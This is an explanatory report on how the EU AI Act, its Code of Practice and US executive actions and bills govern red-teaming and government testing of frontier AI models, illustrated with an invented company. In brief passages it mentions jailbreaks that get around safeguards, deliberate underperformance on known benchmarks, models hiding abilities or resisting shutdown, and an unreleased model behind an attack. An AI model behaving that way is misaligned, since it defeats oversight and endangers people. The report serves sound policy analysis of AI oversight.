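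Article 55's "state of the art" standard is stricter than the one the US state laws apply, and it becomes more demanding as attack methods improve. The single afternoon of testing that satisfied Larkfield's auditor in Illinois would very probably be too little to comply with EU law, whatever the company's framework promised. But Article 55 does not set a required number of attacks or a pass mark, so a developer cannot be sure in advance how much testing is enough.

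The AI Act's formal certification system applies to "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements for data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. In many cases the provider does the assessment itself, but in some an authorized outside body must do it. If a recruitment company builds a hiring tool on Larkfield's model, the recruitment company must assess the tool and Larkfield must still test the model under Article 55, because neither check replaces the other.

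The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), but it did not postpone the duties for frontier developers.

### The Code of Practice: from a list of risks to a test

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) provides the detail missing from Article 55 and sets out one way to comply with it. The Commission appointed Samwald, Bengio and colleagues as independent experts to lead the drafting, and they took comments from developers and civil society over several rounds. The Commission published the code in July 2025.

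A company that signs the Safety and Security chapter starts by writing a safety framework. It must give the AI Office the full text, whereas the US state laws let developers redact what they publish. It then looks for the systemic risks that its model might create. Four are compulsory for every model, as Kodama and Chen summarize them:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
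- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people
- loss of human control over the model

The company must also look for other risks, using information about similar models and past incidents, and write scenarios describing how each risk could lead to harm.

Next, the signatory tests the model. The Code lists red-teaming as one possible method, alongside methods such as benchmarks and studies of how much a model improves people's performance at a dangerous task. But the act itself requires adversarial testing, so a signatory cannot choose a benchmark instead. The tests must include some open-ended exploration, because a fixed list of questions will miss behavior that nobody expected.

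Besides testing the plain chatbot, the company must consider the other software that customers may foreseeably connect to the model and the computing power available when people use it. Larkfield's original test would not meet this requirement because it ignored the web browser that customers could add.

The testers need enough skill, time and access to find problems. Depending on the risk, they may need the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning, and a version with few or no safeguards, which shows what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards or stealing the model. According to Kodama and Chen, the Code recommends at least 20 business days of access before release, as well as adequate staff and computing power. That is a short time to test for four kinds of catastrophe, though far longer than Larkfield's afternoon.

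The company then combines the test results with its scenarios to estimate how likely each harm is and how severe it would be. It can express the estimate as a probability or as a word such as "moderate", which makes it hard to compare companies' estimates.

### Outside evaluators and the objection from industry

Signatories must have both their own staff and qualified independent evaluators test a new model. According to CSIS, a developer may skip the outside tests if the model is similar to an existing one that is considered safe enough, or if the developer cannot find suitable evaluators. In either case, it must justify the omission to the AI Office.

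The exception for similar models saves evaluators from repeating work after a minor update. The exception for developers that can't find suitable evaluators is more worrying, because those evaluators are likely to be scarcest for new kinds of risk, where a second opinion is most valuable. A developer could also qualify for this exception by starting its search too late, unless the AI Office checks how hard it tried.

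After release, the developer must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. No US state law discussed in earlier sections gives outside researchers similar rights.

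According to CSIS, industry objected that compulsory outside evaluation goes beyond the AI Act. Article 55 supports the objection, because it requires an evaluation without specifying who must carry it out. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who helped lead the drafting, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". His argument is a good reason to require outside evaluation, but it does not show that the act already does.

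A better legal reply is that the Code is voluntary, so a company can refuse to sign it and show in another way that its tests reflect the state of the art. But as outside testing becomes normal practice, it will be harder to argue that internal tests alone meet that standard.

### The developer's decision that a risk is acceptable

Before release, the developer must decide whether the model's risks are acceptable. To do this, it divides each risk into measurable tiers, based mainly on what models can do. CSET points out that the developer must define the tiers before comparing its risk estimates with them, which makes it harder to adjust the tiers to fit the result.

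For biological weapons, Larkfield might put a model in tier 1 if it only repeats what a search engine finds, in tier 2 if it helps a biology graduate through a difficult laboratory step, and in tier 3 if it guides an untrained person through the whole process. At least one tier has to be higher than the model has reached, so that the framework has a warning level for later models. The framework also describes the safeguards each tier requires.

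The developer must add a safety margin for anything its tests might have missed. In Larkfield's original test, the model gave dangerous help in 7 of 100 conversations, and the limit was 10. With only 100 conversations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 14%, so Larkfield would need a larger test or a lower result to be confident of meeting its own limit. The safeguards must also withstand deliberate attacks, so Larkfield would have trouble justifying a system that lets the same user try repeatedly.

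If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it and repeat the assessment before developing the model further, using it internally or releasing it. A signatory has therefore promised to hold back a model that fails the assessment, which SB 53 does not itself require.

The obvious criticism is that the developer sets the limit, measures the model against it and announces that the model has passed. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, was more optimistic and predicted that the Code would move companies toward safer practices.

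The best reply to the criticism is that the developer's decision is not final. The developer must explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and the Commission, unlike California's officials, can reject the explanation because the act itself requires developers to reduce systemic risk.

But neither the act nor the Code gives a number for acceptable risk. If Larkfield decides that a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a deadly epidemic is acceptable, the AI Office has no official figure to compare it with. The Office would have to argue from other developers' practices or from how other industries treat similar dangers. A numerical limit from the Commission would make such disputes easier to settle, but estimates of catastrophic risk are so uncertain that developers and officials could still disagree about whether a model met the limit.

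### The report to the AI Office

The developer explains all this in a Model Report. It must contain every test result that matters for understanding the risks, a detailed argument for why the remaining risk is acceptable, and the conditions under which that argument would fail. For each relevant test, the developer must include at least five randomly chosen samples of testers' inputs and the model's responses, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random selection makes it harder to show only flattering examples. The developer must also include any available reports from the outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality.

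These are the dates for an imaginary Larkfield model, if the company uses all the time the rules allow:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 4, 2027 | Larkfield learns that a training run will pass 10^25 operations |
| January 18 | It notifies the Commission and can contest the presumption |
| February 15 | It completes its safety framework |
| February 22 | The AI Office receives the full framework |
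| Early May | Testers start work, to have 20 business days before release |
| June 1 | Larkfield releases the model, and the AI Office receives the Model Report |
| December 1 | Larkfield updates the report, if this is still one of its most capable models |

The AI Office may therefore receive the report on the same day customers receive the model. If the Office considers Larkfield to be acting in good faith, Larkfield can submit a shorter interim report on June 1 and the full one by June 22. The interim report must still justify the decision to release the model. The arrangement is not a license, since officials will usually be checking a model that is already on sale.

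The public may learn less than officials do, because signatories need to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only if necessary to address systemic risk. California's law always requires large developers to publish their frameworks. Europeans might therefore have to rely on the AI Office to notice a weak test that Californians could read about on the developer's website.

Signatories must also report serious incidents. The deadlines run from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. Signatories have five days to report a serious cyberattack that involved their model, even if nobody was hurt. California's narrower definition of an incident would probably exclude most such attacks.

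### Signatories and companies that refuse

According to Kodama and Chen, the chapter's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, while Meta declined to sign the Code. Samwald and colleagues state in the Code that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the act. A formal European technical standard would offer companies more protection, because the Commission would have to presume that a company following it had met the duties the standard covers.

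A company that refuses to sign the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". In its guidelines, the European Commission suggests that the company compare its measures with those in the Code and explain the differences. The Commission also warns that the company may face more requests for information and for access to its models. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*.

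This weakens the reply that the Code is voluntary. Meta can choose other safeguards, but it may have to justify them against a document it rejected. The Commission can reasonably defend its extra requests, because it knows less about how a company that rejected the Code manages risk and needs more information to check this. The requests would be unfair only if officials kept making them after the company had fully explained its approach.

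### What the Commission can do

If the AI Office reads Larkfield's report and doubts that the testers tried hard enough, it can start with a "structured dialogue" with the company. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the Commission can then demand the test records and any other information it needs to check compliance.

If those are not enough, the AI Office can test the model itself or use independent experts appointed by the Commission, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. It can also run tests to investigate a systemic risk, even if it does not suspect the developer of breaking a rule. None of the three US state laws discussed earlier clearly gives officials a right to test a model.

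Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request better safeguards if the tests raise a serious and well-supported concern. It can also request that Larkfield restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is "necessary and appropriate". Although these are requests, a developer that ignores one risks a fine. Larkfield could instead offer its own solution, such as a limit on repeated attempts, and the Commission could make that commitment binding.

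Article 93 also has an odd gap. It lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright, but not with Article 55, which contains the testing duty. If Larkfield skipped adversarial testing, the Commission might not be able to use this clause to require it. The gap is awkward but not very serious, because the Commission could still fine Larkfield for the breach or test the model itself.

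Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and it must consider commitments under the Code when setting the amount. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so appealing carries some risk for the company.

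### The implementing regulation of July 2026

Articles 92 and 101 left the procedures for tests and fines to implementing acts, which are binding rules that the Commission adopts to apply a law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on July 20, covers both subjects. It took effect on August 10, about a week after the enforcement powers began. An implementing regulation from March 2025 had already set up the scientific panel.

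The new regulation allows the Commission to request a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer must not impose limits that would seriously impede the tests, such as making the model too slow to attack thousands of times. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging of the testers' activity. Otherwise the developer could see which attacks officials were trying and block only those, without fixing the underlying weakness.

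When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. A past contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, which is sensible because many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned by working with the companies that build them. Developers can object to an expert's appointment but cannot choose a replacement, so an expert has less reason to please them than an auditor in Illinois does.

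The regulation's strongest provision lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens a formal case, including keeping a model off the market. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health, and initial evidence that the developer has broken the act. In principle, the Commission could stop Larkfield's release in May, before the Model Report arrived. It would have to rely on the framework, answers to earlier questions, and the reports for Larkfield's previous models, each of which must describe the next six months of planned development.

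A developer would probably challenge the first such order in court. Articles 92 and 101 let the Commission set procedures but do not mention interim orders, so a developer could argue that the regulation creates a power that legislators never granted. The Commission could reply that it can already request a model's withdrawal and has only added a faster procedure. A limit on how long an interim order can last would make the power easier to defend, but the regulation sets none, whereas provisional orders under the FRONTIER Act would expire after 45 days.

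Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer can see the documents the findings are based on, although only its outside lawyers and experts may read some of the confidential ones. The Commission normally has five years from a violation to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts the five-year period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court.

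These rules set out how the Commission may investigate, but not how many attacks a developer must try or how much risk is unacceptable. Those standards still have to come from the Code and the judgment of officials.

### Early enforcement and staffing

By early December 2026, the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months. A fine in that time would have been very quick, since the Commission must first gather evidence, send its findings and consider the reply. It is more likely to start with requests for information and structured dialogues, which the act does not require it to announce. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

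Whistleblowers could help in the meantime, because an employee may be the only person able to tell officials that a developer left a bad test result out of its report. Employees whose contracts fall under EU law have had enforceable protection against retaliation since August 2026, and the AI Office accepts their reports online.

How well the system works will depend heavily on the AI Office's staff. In a July 2025 statement, the experts who led the drafting of the Code praised the people the Office had hired but said there were too few of them. They supported a call to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the act to 200. They also warned that constant urgent deadlines left nobody responsible for tracking frontier developments. This is a serious weakness because the Office has to judge whether a developer's tests reflect the state of the art.

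The same experts wanted the Commission to copy the UK's AI Security Institute, which had no regulations to enforce but had recruited specialists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The institute approached candidates directly, hired them quickly, and paid technical staff well above normal government salaries. The Commission can fill some gaps by appointing outside experts, but it still needs its own staff to decide which models to test and whether the results justify taking a product off the market.

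## US federal testing by executive action

The United States has no statute like the EU's AI Act, so presidents have arranged federal testing of frontier models through executive orders, voluntary agreements and export controls. President Biden ordered developers to report their red-team results, but President Trump revoked the order before the detailed rule was final. In June 2026, Trump signed an order inviting developers to let the government test their models before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two Anthropic models, and Anthropic took them off the market. Commerce lifted the restrictions after 18 days without publishing any test that the models had passed.

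### Red-team reports under the Defense Production Act

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. An executive order mainly instructs federal agencies, so it needs a statute behind it to impose duties on private companies. This order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry's role in national defense. It directed the Commerce Department to use the act to collect information about powerful AI models and large computing clusters, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024).

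In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule to make this reporting routine. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a company would have had to report a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or a fast-networked cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that threshold, running at full theoretical speed, would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days (10^6 seconds). The cluster threshold would therefore have covered companies that could soon train a frontier model, even if they had not started.

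Companies would have reported every quarter on their current work and their plans for the next six months. BIS would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. According to WorldECR's *Commerce proposes new rules to monitor advanced AI capabilities* (2024), the answers would have covered development work, cybersecurity and red-teaming results, including tests for dangerous capabilities.

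Larkfield AI, the invented company from earlier sections, would have had to tell BIS that its model gave dangerous help in 7 of 100 test conversations. BIS could have asked why the testers had not connected the model to a web browser. But the rule set no pass mark and gave BIS no power to delay a release. The rule's main advantage over California's SB 53 was that officials would have learned about a large training run months before the model existed.

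The Bureau of Industry and Security took comments on its proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), until October 11, 2024. Trump revoked Order 14110 on his first day in office, January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That removed the instruction behind the rule, which was still only a proposal in February 2026. Developers never came under a permanent duty to file the quarterly reports, though the threshold of 10^26 operations remains in the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

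### Voluntary tests at the Commerce Department

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of developers to five.

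Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls the new agreements "a sharp change" for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. One reason was that models had become much better at hacking. Anthropic had announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could exploit weaknesses in major operating systems without human help, and had shared it with 50 organizations so they could find and fix flaws in their software. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to share it with another 70, partly for national security reasons.

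CAISI concentrates on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It can test models before and after release, and developers may give it versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The EU's Code of Practice calls for similar access. Testing a model with and without safeguards shows how much the safeguards reduce dangerous help. For example, Larkfield's chatbot might give such help in 7 of 100 conversations with safeguards and in 80 of 100 without them.

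The public sees little of this work. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing. CAISI published some evaluations, but in June 2026 administration officials told it to pause public reports while they put Trump's new order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

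The pause had not ended by November, when *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, reported that the center had no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. The center also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in an order of September 29 (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

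Some people told the AP that closer ties to the president could bring the center more influence and money. That may be true, but the ties are hard to reconcile with secret results. If the center published its findings, outsiders could notice when a report on a favored company was oddly mild, but for now they would have to rely on a leak.

### Executive Order 14409: an invitation to test

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. It creates a classified process for deciding which models are dangerous enough to review and a voluntary framework for reviewing them. The Federal Register published the full text on June 5 as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

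Under the order, a model becomes a "covered frontier model" when it reaches a level of "advanced cyber capabilities" that officials set using classified benchmarks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides whether a model has reached that level after consulting other officials. The developer can ask whether its model is covered, and officials may share their assessment "as appropriate". The EU, by contrast, publishes its criteria for classifying models, as Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) points out.

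Keeping the benchmark questions secret makes sense, because a developer that knew them could train its model to do badly on them, and the questions might reveal hacking techniques. The reason for keeping even a general description of the threshold secret is less clear. Officials could announce that a model is covered if it can break into a well-defended company network without human help, and still keep the test networks secret.

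The benchmarks also cover only hacking. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered model. CAISI could still test it for biological risks if the developer had an agreement.

Under the framework, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft called for at least 90 days of access before public release, according to a May *Scoop* from Axios (2026). The final wording sets only a maximum, so a developer could allow just three days and still be within the framework. However, the 30 days come before the first release to partners, so a developer that starts with partners could give officials more time before public release.

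The order does not specify what happens if officials find something alarming. They have no pass mark to apply and no power under the order to make the developer wait. The Congressional Research Service lists other possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, and the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also relies on existing budgets.

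The order's section on frontier models states that nothing in it "shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This prevents officials from using that section as the legal basis for a license, but it does not forbid them to require one under another law. A later section leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department soon used some of its powers.

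### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The order gave officials until August 1 to design the framework. On August 3 the White House announced that it had met the deadline, but would not disclose what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and others. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the framework.

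Officials let companies suggest changes to a draft of the White House framework for testing AI models. The companies could not take the final document home, and officials did not allow anyone to scan or photograph it, so the companies are "essentially relying on memory", according to Axios's September report *Scoop* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the document on September 10.

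Outsiders know about the framework from attendees' accounts. An August *Scoop* from Axios (2026) reports that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and "national security risks", but does not clearly define either term. Several offices share the review, which lasts up to 30 days. During that time, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

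Testing a nearly finished model is a sensible way to check the product customers will get, including its safeguards. It is a poor way to catch dangers inside the company, and would probably have missed the unreleased OpenAI model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face. The limit on employees' access might reduce such risks during the review, but staff may have been using the model for months by then. Axios also reported in September that the framework has no process for companies to publicly disclose incidents their models cause before release.

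The exclusion of open models is also hard to justify on safety grounds. A developer can switch off a closed model after a mistake but cannot withdraw an open model that people have already downloaded, so testing before release is more valuable for open models. Nolan reports that some smaller developers dislike the exclusion because they worry that customers will prefer closed products that look government-approved.

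The secrecy drew criticism from both supporters and opponents of AI regulation. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. ARI, which wants strict federal rules, compared the framework to a rulebook that only the companies have read. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. An unpublished rule may be too weak for one company and too harsh for another, so both complaints could be right.

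In late September the White House added a public document, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It calls for independent audits, internal controls to monitor each model's abilities and alignment, and a board-level committee to review progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump described it as "morally binding", but no one announced any means of enforcing it. Unlike the August framework, it gives customers and journalists a public pledge to hold companies to, so they can ask, for example, whether Meta's audit has taken place.

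### June 2026: a license for two Anthropic models

Anthropic had recently released its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on June 12. In the letter, Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

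Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter because Commerce informs one company that a particular product now needs a license. Commerce can do this without first writing a general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes export controls on AI models, and on mere access to them, as unprecedented.

US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so the letter's restriction also covered foreign customers in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not order Anthropic to stop serving Americans, but an online service cannot easily check every user's nationality. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

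The reasons were only partly clear. The Standing's *Commerce Department forces Anthropic to disable two AI models* (2026), published on an anonymous website, reports that officials believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that the letter gave no details. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Reuters saw a copy of the letter and reported that Lutnick cited a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The two explanations are compatible, since a foreign spy agency could exploit weak safeguards, but requiring a license for foreigners would not stop an American criminal from doing the same.

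Anthropic's senior technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15 to negotiate. Three days later, Representative Sam Liccardo sent Lutnick questions about what he called "a significant new application of export control authorities" (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

On June 26, Lutnick partly relented in a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to approved organizations without a license. These included major US companies and government agencies, and the exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The exemption did not cover Fable 5.

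On June 30, Commerce withdrew the controls on both models. The final letter came 18 days after the first, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

### What the models had to pass

No public document names a test, a score or a list of safeguards that Anthropic had to satisfy. The June 26 letter credited the company with "significant progress" and a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards", but did not explain either, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick had considered the "diversion risks" and found appropriate safeguards in place. On June 30 he referred to the diversion risks "now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The word "now" suggests a change,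 which Lutnick did not explain.

"Diversion" is a term from export law that usually means goods reach someone other than the approved buyer, as when a middleman resells a machine tool to a weapons factory. The term is less clear for an AI model, where it could mean at least three things. A foreign agency might sign up under a false name, steal the model's weights, or get past the safeguards that stop the model from helping with an attack. Identity checks would address the first, better computer security the second, and stronger safeguards the third. The published parts of the letters do not show which of these remedies Commerce wanted.

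Export regulations allow Commerce to require a license when it sees an "unacceptable risk" that a product will reach a foreign military intelligence user, but they don't specify how much risk is unacceptable. That standard is about as vague as the "unreasonable risk" that Governor Hochul objected to in the first version of New York's RAISE Act. New York would have had to defend its interpretation in court, whereas the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions like Lutnick's from notice-and-comment rulemaking and from the usual court review of agency action. Anthropic would therefore have had few ways to challenge the letter beyond a constitutional claim.

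Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Ten days before the letter, Trump had ordered several agencies to work out together which models were dangerous. But that process did not exist yet, and Commerce officials who believed that a model on sale was unsafe could not reasonably have waited until August.

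Speed is the best argument for a power like this. If a model can help an enemy break into a power grid, a government should be able to stop it within hours, and it may have to keep the evidence secret. The need for speed justifies acting before explaining, but the government should still explain afterward, and by June 30 the emergency was over.

Without an explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic fixed the problem, the problem had been exaggerated, or the company simply agreed to something officials wanted. A competitor with the same weakness does not know what to repair. Developers may become less willing to report flaws to the government if a report can lead to a worldwide shutdown that they do not know how to get reversed. And because the standard is unknown, nobody can show that an administration has applied it more harshly to a company it dislikes.

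The episode also makes the reviews under Order 14409 less voluntary in practice, because it gives developers a strong reason to take part and to accept whatever changes officials suggest. OpenAI worked closely with the government before it released GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Google announced on July 21 that it had given officials early access to a cybersecurity model, according to Forlini. Both companies may have wanted expert help, and both already had testing agreements, but they had also just seen Commerce take a competitor's best products off the market.

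Commerce could publish a test without revealing any secrets. Suppose it restricts Larkfield's model because users can too easily get help with cyberattacks. The department's letter could state that Larkfield may restore access once government testers succeed in no more than 5 of 1,000 attempts. Commerce could keep the attempts themselves classified, much as the European Commission can hide its testers' activity from the developer. Larkfield would know its target, competitors could check their own models against it, and Congress could ask whether 5 was too many.

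Commerce could also give each order an expiry date and require written findings to renew it. The emergency procedure in July's FRONTIER Act includes both, but the bill would not limit export controls. Even if Congress passed it, a future secretary could send another letter like the one of June 12. The "protocols and standards" that Anthropic agreed to work on might be the closest thing to a federal safety standard for these models, but neither side has published them.

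## US bills for government testing and blocking of models

Several bills in Congress would require federal testing of frontier models. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (S. 2938) would bar developers from releasing a model unless they take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy, but the model would not have to pass. Some proposals from 2026 would have the National Security Agency (NSA) examine models but would not clearly give it the power to reject them, and others would let officials block a model or shut it down. OpenAI and Anthropic have written their own plans, which would give the government little power to stop a release.

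### What S. 2938 would make developers hand over

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced S. 2938 on September 29, 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The department is a plausible choice because its national laboratories design nuclear weapons, run some of the world's fastest computers and have long experience of keeping secrets.

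The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. It has no revenue or spending test, so a small laboratory with one large model would have the same duties as Google. It also covers anyone who owns or "substantially modifies" such a system for commercial use, which could include a startup that fine-tunes a large open model. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. This requirement would protect companies from a sudden expansion of the law, but it could leave the threshold too high as developers learn to build dangerous models with less compute.

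A company's duties would begin when it took steps to start a training run. From then on, it would have to give the Secretary whatever the program needed, on request. The bill lists what this may include:

- the system's underlying code
- the data used to train it
- the model's weights
- the software that runs it
- detailed information about its training and design

With all of this, officials could run the model on their own computers, remove its safeguards and look for dangerous material in its training data. But the bill has no rules on how the department must store the weights or who may see them, even though stealing the government's copy would give a thief the same model as stealing the developer's.

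The bill is more specific about red-teaming than the state laws are. The department's methods must "match or exceed" the jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) that it expects in the real world. The red-teamers need expertise comparable to that of "sophisticated malicious actors". Larkfield AI, the invented company from earlier sections, could not have met that standard by having one employee test its model for an afternoon. Where feasible, the department must also arrange independent outside assessments and "blind model evaluations". The bill does not define "blind", but it probably means that testers would not know whose model they were testing, which would make it harder to favor a company.

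The tests are meant to estimate how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Red-teamers can test for some of the incidents on the bill's list, such as a model hiding its abilities or trying to avoid being shut down, but they can't observe others in a laboratory, such as a "significant erosion" of healthy labor markets. The bill also defines losing control very broadly, to include any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. A chatbot that writes 300 words when its operator asked for 200 would technically count.

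### Whether a model has to pass

The bill would forbid a developer to deploy a system unless the developer participates in the program and hands over what the Secretary requests. It contains no safety criteria for models to meet, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that it would keep a model off the market until it met "required safety criteria". After the tests, the department would send the developer a formal report on the risks it found. It would also develop recommended safeguards, but the bill does not require anyone to adopt them.

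Suppose the department's red team gets dangerous help from Larkfield's model in 60 of 100 conversations. Larkfield would receive an alarming report but could still release the model the next day. However, it could not release even a harmless model if it refused to hand over the training data.

A developer that fails to participate, withholds materials or releases a model while out of compliance owes at least $1 million for each day of the violation, and the bill sets no maximum. The fine applies only to these violations, so Larkfield would owe nothing for releasing the dangerous model.

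The department might still gain something close to a veto in practice, because the bill does not define "participate" or set a deadline for finishing a test. Suppose Larkfield hands over everything on March 1 and wants to release its model on April 1, but the testers have not started by then. Larkfield would argue that it has participated. Officials might answer that participating means completing the tests, or they might keep asking for more materials. With at least $1 million a day at stake, most companies would wait. The bill itself gives developers no hearing or appeal, so Larkfield would have to rely on general administrative law.

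The ban on deployment would apply from the day of enactment because the bill gives it no separate start date, but the department would have up to 90 days to create the program. A court would probably not punish a company for not joining a program that did not yet exist, but adding a sentence to the bill would remove the doubt.

*Review* (2025), from the security regulation blog Chemical Facility Security News, concluded that the bill gives the department no power to regulate developers but that its penalties create "a de facto regulatory scheme." It also predicted that active regulation would follow. The bill makes that fairly likely, since the Secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. The program would also develop options for dealing with artificial superintelligence, including nationalization.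 It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

S. 2938 is therefore mainly a way of gathering evidence for a later law. Hawley likewise said that it would leave Congress and the public "better informed about potential risks". There is a good argument for gathering evidence first, because officials who have tested several models will be better placed to choose a pass mark than legislators who have tested none. However, the public might not learn much, because the tests would be classified and the bill requires reports to developers and Congress but no public version. The bill also provides no new funding.

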